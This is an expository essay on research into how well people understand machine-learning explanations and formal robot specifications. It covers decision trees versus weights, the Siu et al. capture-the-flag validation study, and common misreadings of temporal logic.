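Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, trained one neural network to classify wines by quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six attributes for each. They called the outputs Type 1 and Type 2 so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms. Each participant learned about one network from a decision tree, a set of weights, or a random mixture of the two.

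The trees and weights were surrogates for the network, and the researchers chose test cases on which each surrogate agreed with it 90% of the time. Someone who followed either surrogate perfectly would therefore score 90% on forward simulation.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues recruited 340 people online. Each did 40 forward simulation trials, learning the network's answer after each one, and then 40 counterfactual trials without feedback. They report 27,600 trials in all, though 340 people doing 80 each would make 27,200. Another 300 people failed the comprehension questions at the start, so, as in the alien experiments, the results cover only people who had shown they could follow the format.

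On some trials participants could see the explanation, and on others they had to work from memory. This is how often they predicted the network's output correctly:

| | Explanation visible | From memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wine, rules | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Wine, weights | no significant difference | 72.3% |
| Mushrooms, rules | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, weights | 65.6% | no significant difference |

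Hiding the tree lowered people's scores by 11 points on wine and 15 on mushrooms. Hiding the weights made no significant difference on either, nor did hiding the explanations from people who had seen a mixture of them.

The researchers had first asked 24 university students to think aloud while doing the same tasks, and those interviews help explain the gap. To follow a tree from memory, students had to recall the first attribute, its threshold, which question came next, and so on. One student remembered a threshold as 0.56 when it was 0.72. A mistake like this can lead the reader to the wrong branch, where the remaining questions don't apply to the case. Someone who recalls each step correctly 80% of the time will get through a three-question path without a mistake only about half the time.

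Students given weights used two strategies. Some did rough arithmetic and ignored small contributions. Others remembered only which way each attribute pushed the result, then checked whether its value was high or low. One student mostly predicted mushrooms this way from their height and width. People who do this hardly need the numbers, so they lose little when the numbers disappear. People using weights also get more practice, because the same weights apply to every case, while a question at the bottom of a three-level tree comes up in only about one case in four if cases spread evenly.

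The amount of material to remember doesn't seem to be the main problem. Some participants got a simpler version, with a tree two questions deep instead of three, or three weights instead of six, and this had no significant effect on accuracy.

People may also not have remembered the weights. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so no group learned from feedback alone. After seeing the network's answer 20 or 30 times, a person could notice that wines with a lot of alcohol are usually Type 2 without using the weights, and would then do equally well whether or not the weights were visible. The mushroom results give some reason to suspect this, since people looking at the weights scored only about 2 points higher than people trying to remember a tree.

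*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a companion study by the same researchers, also suggests that people often stop using weights when they can't see them. In the study, 335 people predicted a model's outputs with different kinds of explanation. One kind listed how much each attribute had contributed to that prediction, so readers only had to add up the contributions. The researchers inferred people's strategies from their answers. Everyone who wasn't guessing seemed to add up the contributions when they were visible, but only 32% to 65%, depending on the dataset, still seemed to try when they were hidden. The rest went back to relying on a few attributes they thought were important.

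### Why the better format depended on the data

When people had to remember the explanation, they predicted the model's answers about wines better with weights than with rules, by 8 points. When they could see the explanation, they predicted its answers about mushrooms better with rules, by 13 points. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mushroom result. The mushroom tree was slightly smaller, with two fewer outcomes, and the mushroom data were less linear, so the same change in an attribute did not always have the same effect. The missed payment in the bank's rule is an extreme example of this nonlinearity.

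The second reason needs qualifying, because the weights agreed with the network on 90% of the test cases for both mushrooms and wine. Anyone who did the full calculation would have scored 90%. Readers scored 65.6%, so most of the shortfall must have come from skipping the calculation or doing it badly. Nonlinear data could still have lowered their scores by making their shortcuts less reliable.

To find out which shortcuts people used, the researchers built CoXAM (the Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model, where XAI stands for explainable AI), a computer simulation of a person doing the trials. It stores each weight, and each part of a tree, as a separate memory with a strength of

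```
A = ln( t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + … ) − m + noise
```

Each t is the time since one past use of the memory, and m counts the ways in which the memory fails to match what the simulated person is trying to recall. Recall succeeds if A is above a threshold. Leaving out m and the noise, a threshold in the tree that someone used once, 100 seconds ago, has a strength of ln(0.1), or −2.3. Four uses at that distance would raise it to −0.9. The simulation then picks the strategy with the highest value of

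```
V = chance of being right − γ × time taken
```

where γ is how much this person minds spending time.

In the simulation, judging by direction alone was right 73% of the time on wine but only 53% on mushrooms, barely better than guessing. Rough arithmetic was right 48% of the time on wine and 63% on mushrooms. The researchers think the arithmetic was harder for wine because the numbers were larger. If the simulation is right, people given weights had a good simple way to predict the model on wine, but only a mediocre one on mushrooms.

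The researchers adjusted three of CoXAM's settings, including the recall threshold and γ, to fit each participant's forward simulation answers. CoXAM then came close to the average human accuracy in the 12 conditions (two datasets, three formats, explanation visible or hidden), with a correlation of .91 and a typical error of 1.8 points. This good fit doesn't show how well CoXAM would predict new people, because the averages come from the same answers used to adjust the settings. A different mix of strategies might also have produced similar averages.

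Some of its conclusions also depend on assumptions. Simulated people who had seen both formats mostly used the tree, even for wine, where judging by direction was slightly more accurate. They chose the tree because it was faster, taking about 9 seconds instead of 11. But those times depend partly on a built-in assumption that reading one item takes a second, so they are poor evidence that real people chose the tree for its speed.

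### Changing the model's output

In the counterfactual trials, participants had to move one slider, as little as possible, so that the network would give the other output. This task is harder than the version Lage and colleagues used, in which the researchers chose the change. On wine, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. On mushrooms, the two formats did not differ significantly.

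A reader who has the weights can calculate the answer. The total for the wine above is 2 and the weight for alcohol is 2, so lowering the alcohol by slightly more than one percentage point makes the total negative. Some students in the interviews did such calculations while the weights were visible, but nobody did them from memory. Others changed an important attribute until the change felt large enough.

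Students given a tree moved a value across either the first or the last threshold on the path. Crossing the last threshold usually changes the output, because the outcome on the other side is usually the opposite one. Crossing the first sends the case into another part of the tree, where the output may be the same. With either format, some students just repeated a change from an earlier trial.

None of this fully explains why people did so badly with rules on wine. CoXAM's results suggest that much of the problem was the tree itself. When simulated people who could see the wine tree moved a value across one of its thresholds, they changed the tree's output 61% of the time but the network's output only 33% of the time. For those who judged by the direction of the weights, the figures were closer, at 56% and 50%. So although the tree agreed with the network on 90% of the test cases, its thresholds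 were often a poor guide to where the network's output would change.

Real participants with trees also made smaller changes than the others, probably because they stopped just past the printed threshold. In the simulation, participants who went further past the threshold succeeded more often. This suggests that a reader who followed the tree exactly could do worse than one who pushed the slider further than it required.

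The simulation is less reliable on counterfactual trials than on forward simulation. Its average accuracies correlated with participants' average accuracies at .72, with a typical error of 5.5 points. The simulation's estimate is that people repeated an earlier change in about 43% of the rules group's counterfactual trials. The interviews show only that some people do this, and the researchers did not ask the 340 participants how they had decided.

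## Can people tell whether a formal specification is safe once it is put into English?

People mostly cannot, judging by one experiment. In the tests described so far, readers considered one patient, wine or loan applicant at a time, but to judge whether a specification is safe, they have to consider every trajectory it allows. Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to do this for a robot in a simple game. Participants were right 45% of the time, and putting the specification into English did not measurably help.

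### Why roboticists expected people to understand these rules

A robot can learn a task by watching an expert. In a common method, inverse reinforcement learning, a program uses the expert's behaviour to infer a reward function, a score that the expert seems to be trying to maximise. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, cite the criticisms that people may find a reward function hard to understand and correct, and that some goals depend on time in ways a reward function cannot express. Their program looks for an LTL formula that fits the expert's behaviour, favouring simple formulas. They call the results interpretable, presumably because every formula can be put into words. For example, they translate the operator X as "in the next time step".

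Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification*, give a typical example. Their program learned to tell normal ships from suspicious ones by their movements. The normal ships came in from the open sea and went straight to the harbour. The others either veered off to an island or approached it and went back out to sea. With x and y as a ship's position on the map, the program learned this formula for a normal ship:

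```
G[9,14](y > 23.37)  ∧  F[60,60](x < 27.96)
```

The formula classified every ship in the data correctly. In Li and colleagues' English version, normal vessels "eventually reach the harbor in the end" and do not reach the island between seconds 9 and 14.

This English version describes the ships in the data well enough, but it is more reassuring than the formula. A ship could stop at the island at second 30 and still count as normal, because the formula doesn't restrict y after second 14. The English includes the time limits, but a reader could easily conclude that normal ships avoid the island. "Reach the harbor" also overstates the requirement, which is only that the ship be on one side of a line at second 60.

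The same paper has a similar gap in a simpler formula, G[0,39](x > −1.97), which describes cars that go straight ahead. Li and colleagues translate it as "the vehicle always stays at lane 1 for all time". Lane 1 runs from −2 to 2, but the formula has no upper limit, so a car that leaves the lane past x = 2 also satisfies it. A mechanical translation would avoid these mistakes, but it would describe values of x and y instead of lanes and harbours.

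Li and colleagues say they compare their method with earlier ones on error rate, efficiency and interpretability. Their table gives numbers for error rate and efficiency, but for interpretability it only shows the formulas.

Siu told MIT News in 2023 that researchers confuse precise meaning with interpretability, and that almost nobody was checking whether people understood formal specifications. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) still presents learned specifications as "human-interpretable models of system behaviors". *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) makes the narrower claim that natural language is ambiguous, while a formula has a precise meaning that a computer can check.

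### Sixty specifications for capture the flag

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory recruited most of their participants from a pool of volunteers from the general public. They also emailed research groups in formal methods, the branch of computer science that includes formal specifications, but left out groups they were affiliated with.

The participants learned the rules of a capture-the-flag game on a grid. A blue agent has to reach a flag and bring it back to its home region without being caught by red agents. Some games had no red agents, and in the rest the red agents never moved. The participants then read an explanation of STL notation and instructions for reading decision trees, and answered practice questions in each format, with feedback after every one.

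In the main test, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification for the blue agent's plans. There were three possible answers:

- The specification is valid, so every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan that satisfies it loses.

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They earned $5 for finishing and about 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the highest score.

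The specifications came in three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second translated every symbol into English, with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented. The third was a decision tree with the conditions as its questions. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. Siu told MIT News that they amounted to at most a paragraph of text, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

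### What a participant had to work out

Here is a made-up case in the same style. The blue agent starts at home, the flag is six squares away, and one red agent stands between them. Blue has 20 steps to bring the flag home, and it loses if it comes within one square of red. The specification is:

```
F[0,20](distance to flag < 1)
  ∧  F[0,20](distance to home < 1)
  ∧  G[0,20](distance to red > 1)
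```

In indented English, it becomes:

```
All of these are true:
    At some step from 0 to 20:
        blue is less than 1 square from the flag
    At some step from 0 to 20:
        blue is less than 1 square from home
    At every step from 0 to 20:
        blue is more than 1 square from red
```

The tree asks the same three questions in turn, and allows a plan only if the answer to all of them is yes:

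```
On the flag at some step from 0 to 20?
├─ no:  not allowed
└─ yes: At home at some step from 0 to 20?
         ├─ no:  not allowed
         └─ yes: More than 1 square from red at every step?
                  ├─ no:  not allowed
                  └─ yes: allowed
```

A participant might first look for a plan that satisfies the specification. Blue can walk around red to the flag and return the same way, which takes fewer than 20 steps if the detour is short. This rules out the second answer, that no plan can satisfy the specification. The plan also wins, and the three lines seem to cover everything that matters in the game, so the participant may be tempted to answer "valid".

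It is wrong because blue starts at home and so meets the second condition at step 0, before it has moved. Blue could walk to the flag, stay there until time runs out, and satisfy all three conditions without winning. The correct answer is the third one. To repair the specification, its writer would have to specify the order in which the conditions must be met, for example by replacing the first two with F[0,10](at flag ∧ F[0,10](at home)), which means that blue reaches the flag by step 10 and is home again within 10 steps of being there.

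The English version translates the formula exactly and uses no difficult words, but to find the fault, a reader still has to think of a plan that nobody has described. One losing plan shows that a specification is invalid, so a reader who calls it valid has to be sure there are none. With five choices at each step (four directions or staying put), there are about 95 trillion ways to spend 20 steps, so people have to reason about whole groups of plans at once.

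### Worse than always answering "valid"

On average, the participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was better than the score of about 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random, but worse than the score of about 50% expected from always answering "valid", since half of the 60 specifications were valid.

The gap between 45% and 50% could be due to chance, since the mean and standard deviation imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 50%. Still, the average participant did no better than a strategy that never finds a fault.

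Scores varied widely between people. With 30 questions each, chance alone would spread the scores of equally able people by about 9 points, less than half the actual spread. Some participants must have been much better at the task than others, or much more inclined to answer "valid".

People did much better on the valid specifications. They were right about these more often than wrong, by a large margin of 0.82 standard deviations (p = 0.001). They were usually wrong about the invalid specifications, which allowed blue to lose, and that margin was even larger, at 1.12 standard deviations. They scored 45% overall and above 50% on the valid half, so they were right about at most roughly 40% of the invalid half.

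Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to accept a rule whether or not it is correct. The bias makes the good results on valid specifications hard to interpret, because a person who accepts nearly everything will be right about nearly all of them. The errors were also the more dangerous kind, since accepting an unsafe specification puts a faulty robot into use, while rejecting a safe one takes up some of an engineer's time.

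Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder to judge, although Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend in that direction. They suspect other difficulties masked the effect. Their specifications also covered only a narrow range of length and nesting, so the result is no evidence that people would do equally well with a specification of several pages.

### What English did and did not do

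Format had no significant effect on accuracy either. Siu and colleagues conclude that forgetting what the symbols mean cannot explain all of people's difficulties, because the English version had no symbols.

That conclusion is sound, but failing to find a difference does not prove that the formats are equally good. Siu and colleagues do not report accuracy for each format or a confidence interval for the differences between them. Participants made 1,860 judgments, or about 620 per format if the formats appeared equally often. With that many judgments, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 5 or 6 percentage points, and could have missed a larger one if some specifications were much harder than others. It would almost certainly have detected a rise from 45% to 80%. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that translation solves the problem, but it does not rule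 out a small benefit.

The experiment also doesn't show that format never matters. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' study, students described rule sets far more accurately than rule lists, because a rule list leaves some of its conditions unwritten. All three capture-the-flag formats spell out the same conditions, so changing the format could make them easier to read but could not reveal any new ones. And if most of the difficulty lies in imagining plans, people could read the English version more easily and still miss the fault. The experiment measured only the final judgment, so we can't tell whether this happened.

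The participants read a line-by-line translation, not the kind of English that researchers put in their papers. The sentence about ships and harbours, for example, is a summary by people who had seen the data. A summary like that would be more pleasant to read, but it could hide a fault that is visible in the formula.

When participants rated the formats afterwards, they tended to prefer English to the formula and the tree, though the differences were small and the gap in confidence between English and the tree was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Several said it helped to see the meaning of the symbols written out. Opinions were most divided on the tree, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest. A company that asked its users to choose a format would probably end up with English, and might then assume that they could check the rules better than before.

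### Experience helped a little

People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the relationship was modest, and some experienced participants did poorly. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28 (p = 0.019), so familiarity accounts for about 8% of the variation in score ranks.

Some people in Siu and colleagues' study had rated themselves as knowing formal logic because they used everyday arithmetic. The researchers therefore lowered a rating whenever a person's written explanation showed a misunderstanding, but never raised one. This left 13 people who counted as experienced, with a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

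These 13 people were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, by 0.12 standard deviations (p = 0.002). Thirteen people are too few to show that training makes people worse at noticing their own mistakes. If their confidence had differed in the same way as that of the other 49, the p-value would have been about 0.12, which is not significant. Confidence was nearly useless as a guide to correctness in both groups, so an engineer would learn very little by asking an expert whether they are sure.

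### How far the result carries beyond the game

Some features of the experiment probably made people do worse than they would at work. Everyone was new to the task, including the experts, who usually build or use specifications instead of checking them by hand. Siu and colleagues suggest that auditors or quality-assurance staff, who look for broken rules for a living, might do better. The training was short, and nobody had any experience of the game, whereas people who know a real system have an idea of how it tends to fail. A wrong answer cost a participant 67 cents, but a mistake at work might lead to someone being fired or hurt.

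The scoring was also strict. Participants had three possible answers, and those who recognized that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason apparently got no credit. People may therefore have correctly accepted or rejected more than 45% of the specifications. Scores were higher in a follow-up experiment with only two possible answers, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

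Other features made the task easier than real work. The opponents stood still, the specifications were short, and the goal was completely clear. An engineer checking a delivery robot has to deal with moving pedestrians and with goals that are hard to state, such as "don't frighten anyone". Siu and colleagues don't claim that their figures predict performance on real robots. Because some differences made the task harder than real work and others made it easier, nobody can say whether 45% is too low or too high as an estimate.

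The standard was also demanding. Someone could fail to meet it and still learn something useful from the specification, such as roughly where the robot will go. But a claim that people can use specifications to make sure a robot is safe requires a standard this strict, since a single bad trajectory can hurt someone.

People checked the formal specifications badly, but the experiment doesn't show that specifications are harder to check than, say, a program or a neural network. All three formats expressed the same logic, and no other kind of model was included for comparison.

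### The case for formal specifications without the readability claim

Siu and colleagues recommend that researchers stop claiming, for now, that formal specifications are inherently interpretable to humans. They consider even the narrower claim that trained people can use specifications for validation not well supported. Siu told MIT News that the result calls for much more work on how to present specifications and on how people use them. The team also suggests showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they are less likely to accept one by default.

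Defenders of formal methods can reply that the capture-the-flag test gave people a job that belongs to computers, because specifications were never mainly for reading. Engineers originally used them with model checkers, programs that prove mathematically what a system can and cannot do, according to MIT News. A model checker could have answered every question in the test, because winning has an exact definition. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey of the field, bases its case for formal methods on mathematical guarantees, which can cover a robot's long-term behaviour as well as its next move.

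Wayne, a specialist in specifications, points out in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that people often don't know exactly what they want until they try to state it formally. "All messages are logged" leaves open whether the system may log a message twice, delete it later, or lose it if the server fails halfway through. Someone who had to write the capture-the-flag specification might similarly notice that "reach the flag" and "be at home" need an order. Wayne considers writing specifications a skill that people have to learn, like programming, and notes that it is easiest to apply where the goal is simple to state. For example, the specification for CompCert, a program that translates C code for a computer to run, amounts to "this will never miscompile".

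These are good reasons to use formal specifications, but they don't show that people can understand a specification just by reading it. If the skill takes long practice, most of a robot's users won't have it. The model checker also needs a definition of winning, which somebody has to write correctly. Specialists accept this. Nelson (2023), in the formal methods course slides *No More Garbage In*, describes validation as the only way to make sure that a verification tool isn't working from garbage.

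Experts have the same difficulty outside the laboratory. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how a team with a background in logic translated dangerous driving situations from a safety standard into STL. The team ran trial formulas through a tool that displays example behaviours, which often revealed a gap between what a formula meant and what its writer intended. They had expected the tool to help beginners, but found it useful themselves.

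Robot designers still rely on people to inspect specifications. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a system that translates a user's instruction into LTL and then plans movements that satisfy the formula. The plan is correct only relative to that translation, the system's matching of the user's words to objects, and its model of what the robot's actions do. Someone has to inspect the translation to find out whether the formula expresses what the user wanted, which is much the same task that Siu and colleagues gave their participants.

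## Why do people miss faults in rules they can read?

People miss faults either because they misread a rule or because they understand it but don't think of the case where it goes wrong. Training and better wording reduce misreading, but they help much less with finding that case, because the reader still has to pick it out from everything the rule allows.

### Four cards and an "if"

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle now called the selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

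The answer is A and 7. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows a consonant to have an even number too. Most people choose A and 4, or only A.

Psychologists disagree about why. Some have used the puzzle to argue that people don't reason by the rules of logic, while others think the result depends on the context (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022, *Little Tricky Logic*). People do much better when the rule is familiar, such as a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. They have no everyday experience to help them with a rule about v_y between steps 473 and 490.

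### Trained readers make everyday mistakes

A formal language gives "if" one exact meaning, so people trained in one might avoid these errors. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996), in *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods*, set out to test this with Z, a language for specifying software. They report later results in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*. The 120 people in their four main experiments all knew Z and had used it for 4.6 years on average, and nearly all had studied formal logic.

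In one experiment, 40 people worked on problems about "if". One problem describes a program that monitors a nuclear reactor under the rule that if the coolant is above its maximum temperature, the status report is not "OK". The report is not "OK", and the task is to say what follows about the coolant.

Suppose a reactor's report must not be "OK" when the coolant is too hot. If the report is not "OK", it is tempting to conclude that the coolant is too hot, but something else may be wrong with the reactor. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Another tempting mistake, denying the antecedent, is to conclude from a safe coolant temperature that the report must be "OK".

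When people were told that a rule's condition was true and had to say what followed, they were right 98% of the time. When they were told that the result was false and had to reason back to the condition, they were right 83% of the time. For the two kinds of problem with no valid conclusion, Vinter and colleagues report 73% correct for denying the antecedent (concluding that the result is false because the condition is false) and 85% for affirming the consequent (concluding that the condition is true because the result is true). They probably swapped these figures, since their text and statistical model both indicate that affirming the consequent was harder. On some versions of the problem, up to 45% of people affirmed the consequent.

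The wording of a rule made a difference even when its meaning stayed the same. Suppose a missile program has reported a hit, and the reader has to conclude that the missile is at the target. The specification might contain either of these rules:

- If the missile is not at the target, report a miss.
- If the report is a hit, the missile is at the target.

The two versions are logically equivalent when only two reports are possible. The statistical model predicts that an expert will fail to draw the conclusion 4.4% of the time from the first version and 0.5% from the second. For a novice, it predicts about 21% and 3%. The model explains only 18% of the variation in people's answers, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

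In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) tested 25 students near the end of a course on Z. The students correctly answered 89% of the questions about the meaning of symbols and 79% of those about "if". They scored 83% on questions with a single "if", but 66% when one "if" was inside another. They scored lowest, at 63%, on operations whose rules did not cover every situation.

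That last task is the closest to looking for a fault, because the reader has to notice something the rule leaves out. The test had only 14 questions, so the exact gaps between scores mean little, but the students were clearly better at reading the symbols than at working out what followed from them. Siu and colleagues mention a similar result from Vinter's research, in which short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

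### Two mistakes about time

People can make additional kinds of mistakes when rules are written in temporal logic. Greenman and colleagues began studying these mistakes after a roboticist made one while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL) at a research talk and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years, they tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL. Most questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights.

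People often misread "until" in LTL, where "red until blue" means that the blue light comes on at some point and the red light is on at every step before that. If the red light stays on forever and the blue light never comes on, the formula is false. In everyday English, someone can say "wait here until I call" without promising to call, and many people read the formula that way. About half of the 57 students in one round made this mistake when they put formulas into English, as did 9 of the 11 in a later round. Others thought the red light had to go out when the blue one came on, which LTL does not require.

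The other mistake came up when people had to write a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state". Seventeen people, including two formal methods researchers, made an error of this kind:

```
F( red  ∧  X G(¬red) )
```

X means "at the next step", so the formula means that at some point the red light is on, and from the next step onwards it is off for good. Now consider a trajectory in which the light is on, off, on, and then off forever. At the third step the light is on and never comes on again, so the formula is true, although the light has been on twice. The people who wrote it apparently assumed that "eventually" picks out the first time the light comes on. It can pick out any time. A correct version also keeps the light off until then:

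```
(¬red)  U  ( red  ∧  X G(¬red) )
```

Here U stands for "until". Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper, so its authors and presumably some reviewers had read the formula without seeing the problem. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues with over 3,000 answers, reports that 14 more people made the mistake, some of them at a research symposium on temporal logic.

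In the first study, participants made fewer errors reading formulas than writing them. Students got 23% to 24% of their English descriptions of formulas wrong, and 47% of the formulas they wrote. Researchers got 15% of descriptions and 28% of formulas wrong. This is encouraging, because people who check a specification mostly read. But the formulas were one line long, and a description counted as correct if it had the same meaning as the formula, so participants didn't have to judge whether the formula was a good one.

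### English phrases with a second meaning

If symbols cause these mistakes, engineers could write their requirements in English that a computer can also interpret. Several such languages exist, each with a fixed list of sentence patterns that have exact meanings in logic. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested whether people interpret the patterns of one of these languages, HanforPL, the way a computer does.

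Henkel and colleagues showed 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, a one-sentence requirement and a diagram of how a system behaved over a few seconds, then asked whether the behaviour fulfilled the requirement. People with no training in HanforPL were right 75% of the time, and those with some training 79%. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers chose many awkward cases on purpose, so people would probably do better on typical requirements. For the simplest pattern, "it is always the case that R holds", 99% of answers were right.

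For some phrases, people did far worse than by guessing, which means that most of them shared the same wrong reading. Suppose the requirement is that once an alarm becomes active, it stays active for at least ten seconds. In the diagram, the alarm is already active at the start and turns off after three seconds. Formally, this does not break the requirement, because the alarm never *became* active during the diagram. Only 11% to 17% of people answered questions of this kind correctly. The rest seem to have assumed that the alarm was off just before the diagram began, as a real alarm normally would be.

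Over a third of people thought that a system broke the requirement "If R holds, then S holds as well" when S held without R. This is the familiar mistake of reading "if" as "if and only if". Among the six people with little or no training in logic, only one got each of these questions right.

Readers had the most trouble with the phrase "holds after at most". In "R holds after at most 1 second", R has to stay true from then on, but in "if Q holds, then R holds after at most 1 second", R only has to be true briefly. Readers could not have worked out this difference from the English. Henkel and colleagues explain that the inconsistency was an oversight when the language was extended. About half of the answers about the first sentence were correct, compared with about 90% for sentences of the second kind.

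In Henkel and colleagues' study, people with more experience in formal logic tended to answer more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.65), while experience with requirements engineering made no clear difference. To reduce misreading, Henkel and colleagues also propose adding words such as "persistently" and "immediately" where the patterns are ambiguous. But every question was about a single diagram, and someone who reads every phrase correctly can still miss something a rule allows.

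### A rule that permits capture at step 25

In the follow-up study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, one formula required that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Some people described it in almost exactly those words, as a light that blinks, and added that the trajectory must have at least three steps. They missed that the light can never come on under this formula. If it came on once, it would have to be on again two steps later, then two steps after that, and so on without end, but the trajectories in the study were finite.

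These people had translated the symbols correctly. They had not asked which trajectories would satisfy the formula.

The same thing can happen with a rule for the robot from the flag game, which has to reach the flag within 30 steps without ever coming within one square of an opponent. Suppose somebody proposes this rule:

```
F[0,30](distance to flag < 1)  ∧  G[0,20](distance to nearest opponent > 1)
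```

In English, the rule requires the robot to reach the flag within 30 steps and stay away from opponents for the first 20. A robot could satisfy both halves by keeping its distance for 20 steps, walking right past an opponent at step 25, and reaching the flag at step 28, but it would be caught on the way. A program could easily learn this sensible-sounding rule from demonstrations in which the robot had always passed the opponents by step 20.

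Applying the rule and validating it are different questions. With τ for a trajectory, φ for the rule, ψ for the goal, and ⊨ for "satisfies", they are:

```
Application:   Does τ ⊨ φ ?
Validation:    For every τ, if τ ⊨ φ, does τ ⊨ ψ ?
```

In words, application asks whether this trajectory satisfies the rule. Validation asks whether every trajectory that satisfies the rule also satisfies the goal.

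To apply the rule to one trajectory, a person looks up the distance to the flag at up to 31 steps and the distance to the nearest opponent at up to 21. That is at most 52 look-ups, which is tedious but easy. To validate the rule, a person has to come up with the trajectories themselves. Capture the flag offers five choices at each step, so there are 5³⁰, or about 931 quintillion, ways to spend 30 steps. A computer that checked a billion trajectories a second would need nearly 30,000 years to check them all, though walls would reduce the number. Even if we fix the first 20 steps, there are almost 10 million ways to spend the last ten, and the rule doesn't limit how close the player gets to an opponent in any of them.

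One bad trajectory, such as the walk past the opponent at step 25, is enough to show that the rule is faulty, but readers who find a good one still can't tell whether the other trajectories it allows are safe. If one in a hundred of the allowed trajectories ends in capture, someone who picks ten at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no capture.

People checking a rule probably imagine a sensible robot, which avoids opponents whether or not the rule requires it. A planning program that looks for the shortest route need not avoid them after step 20, when the rule no longer requires it. People may therefore miss more faults than if they picked examples at random.

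A careful reader can find this fault without going through any trajectories. They can compare the goal with the rule, notice that one has 30 where the other has 20, and ask what happens in between. This works because the goal and the rule are so alike. It would be much harder with a goal such as "blue wins", which doesn't match any single line of the specification.

### Checking one trajectory and checking them all

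Computer scientists have studied both questions for LTL, and the results differ in the same way. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012), in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds*, describe the usual way to check one finite trajectory, starting at the end and working backwards. At the last step, "eventually at the flag" is true if the robot is at the flag. At any earlier step, it is true if the robot is at the flag now or if it is true at the next step. The computer does one small calculation like this for each part of the formula at each step. The time grows at most with the square of the combined size of the formula and the trajectory, so doubling both at most roughly quadruples it. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner also prove that many processors can share the work efficiently.

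Validating a rule φ against a goal ψ means checking whether φ implies ψ. It does exactly when no trajectory satisfies "φ and not ψ", so the computer has to find out whether any trajectory could. Bauland, Schneider and colleagues (2008) report in *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* that Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that deciding whether an LTL formula can be satisfied is either NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on which temporal operators the formula may use. De Giacomo and Vardi state that deciding implication in LTL is PSPACE-complete, even if every trajectory has to end.

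PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, though solving them may take an enormous amount of time. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The general methods in use can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the formulas. NP-complete problems are also hard to solve in general, but a solution is quick to check once found, like the walk past the opponent.

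These results describe how the work grows in the worst case as formulas get longer. Unless every problem in PSPACE turns out to be easy, they rule out a general method that would make validation as quick as checking one trajectory. A model checker would still find the flag rule's fault almost at once, because it can check large groups of trajectories together. The results also don't measure how hard people find a particular rule. Bauland and colleagues show that the problem sometimes becomes easy when the language has fewer logical connectives.

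Some researchers now design methods with this difference in mind. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program shows users single trajectories to label as acceptable or not, and discards every candidate formula that conflicts with a label. Users never have to find a counterexample themselves, which may take expertise they lack.

### Conditions that make no difference

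Decision trees have a milder version of the problem. A tree makes it easy to see which conditions led to a decision, but harder to see which of them mattered. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found that a path in a tree can include conditions that are irrelevant to its outcome. Here is a small example from a second bank:

```
Has a guarantor?
├─ yes: approve
└─ no:  Earns at least 30,000 a year?
         ├─ yes: Missed a payment in the past year?
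         │        ├─ yes: refuse
         │        └─ no:  approve
         └─ no:  refuse
```

A decision tree refuses an applicant who has no guarantor, earns 50,000 and missed a payment. The path to the refusal lists no guarantor, an income of at least 30,000 and a missed payment. The income is irrelevant, because the tree refuses anyone with no guarantor and a missed payment. An applicant who read the path as a list of reasons might conclude that a good salary had counted against them.

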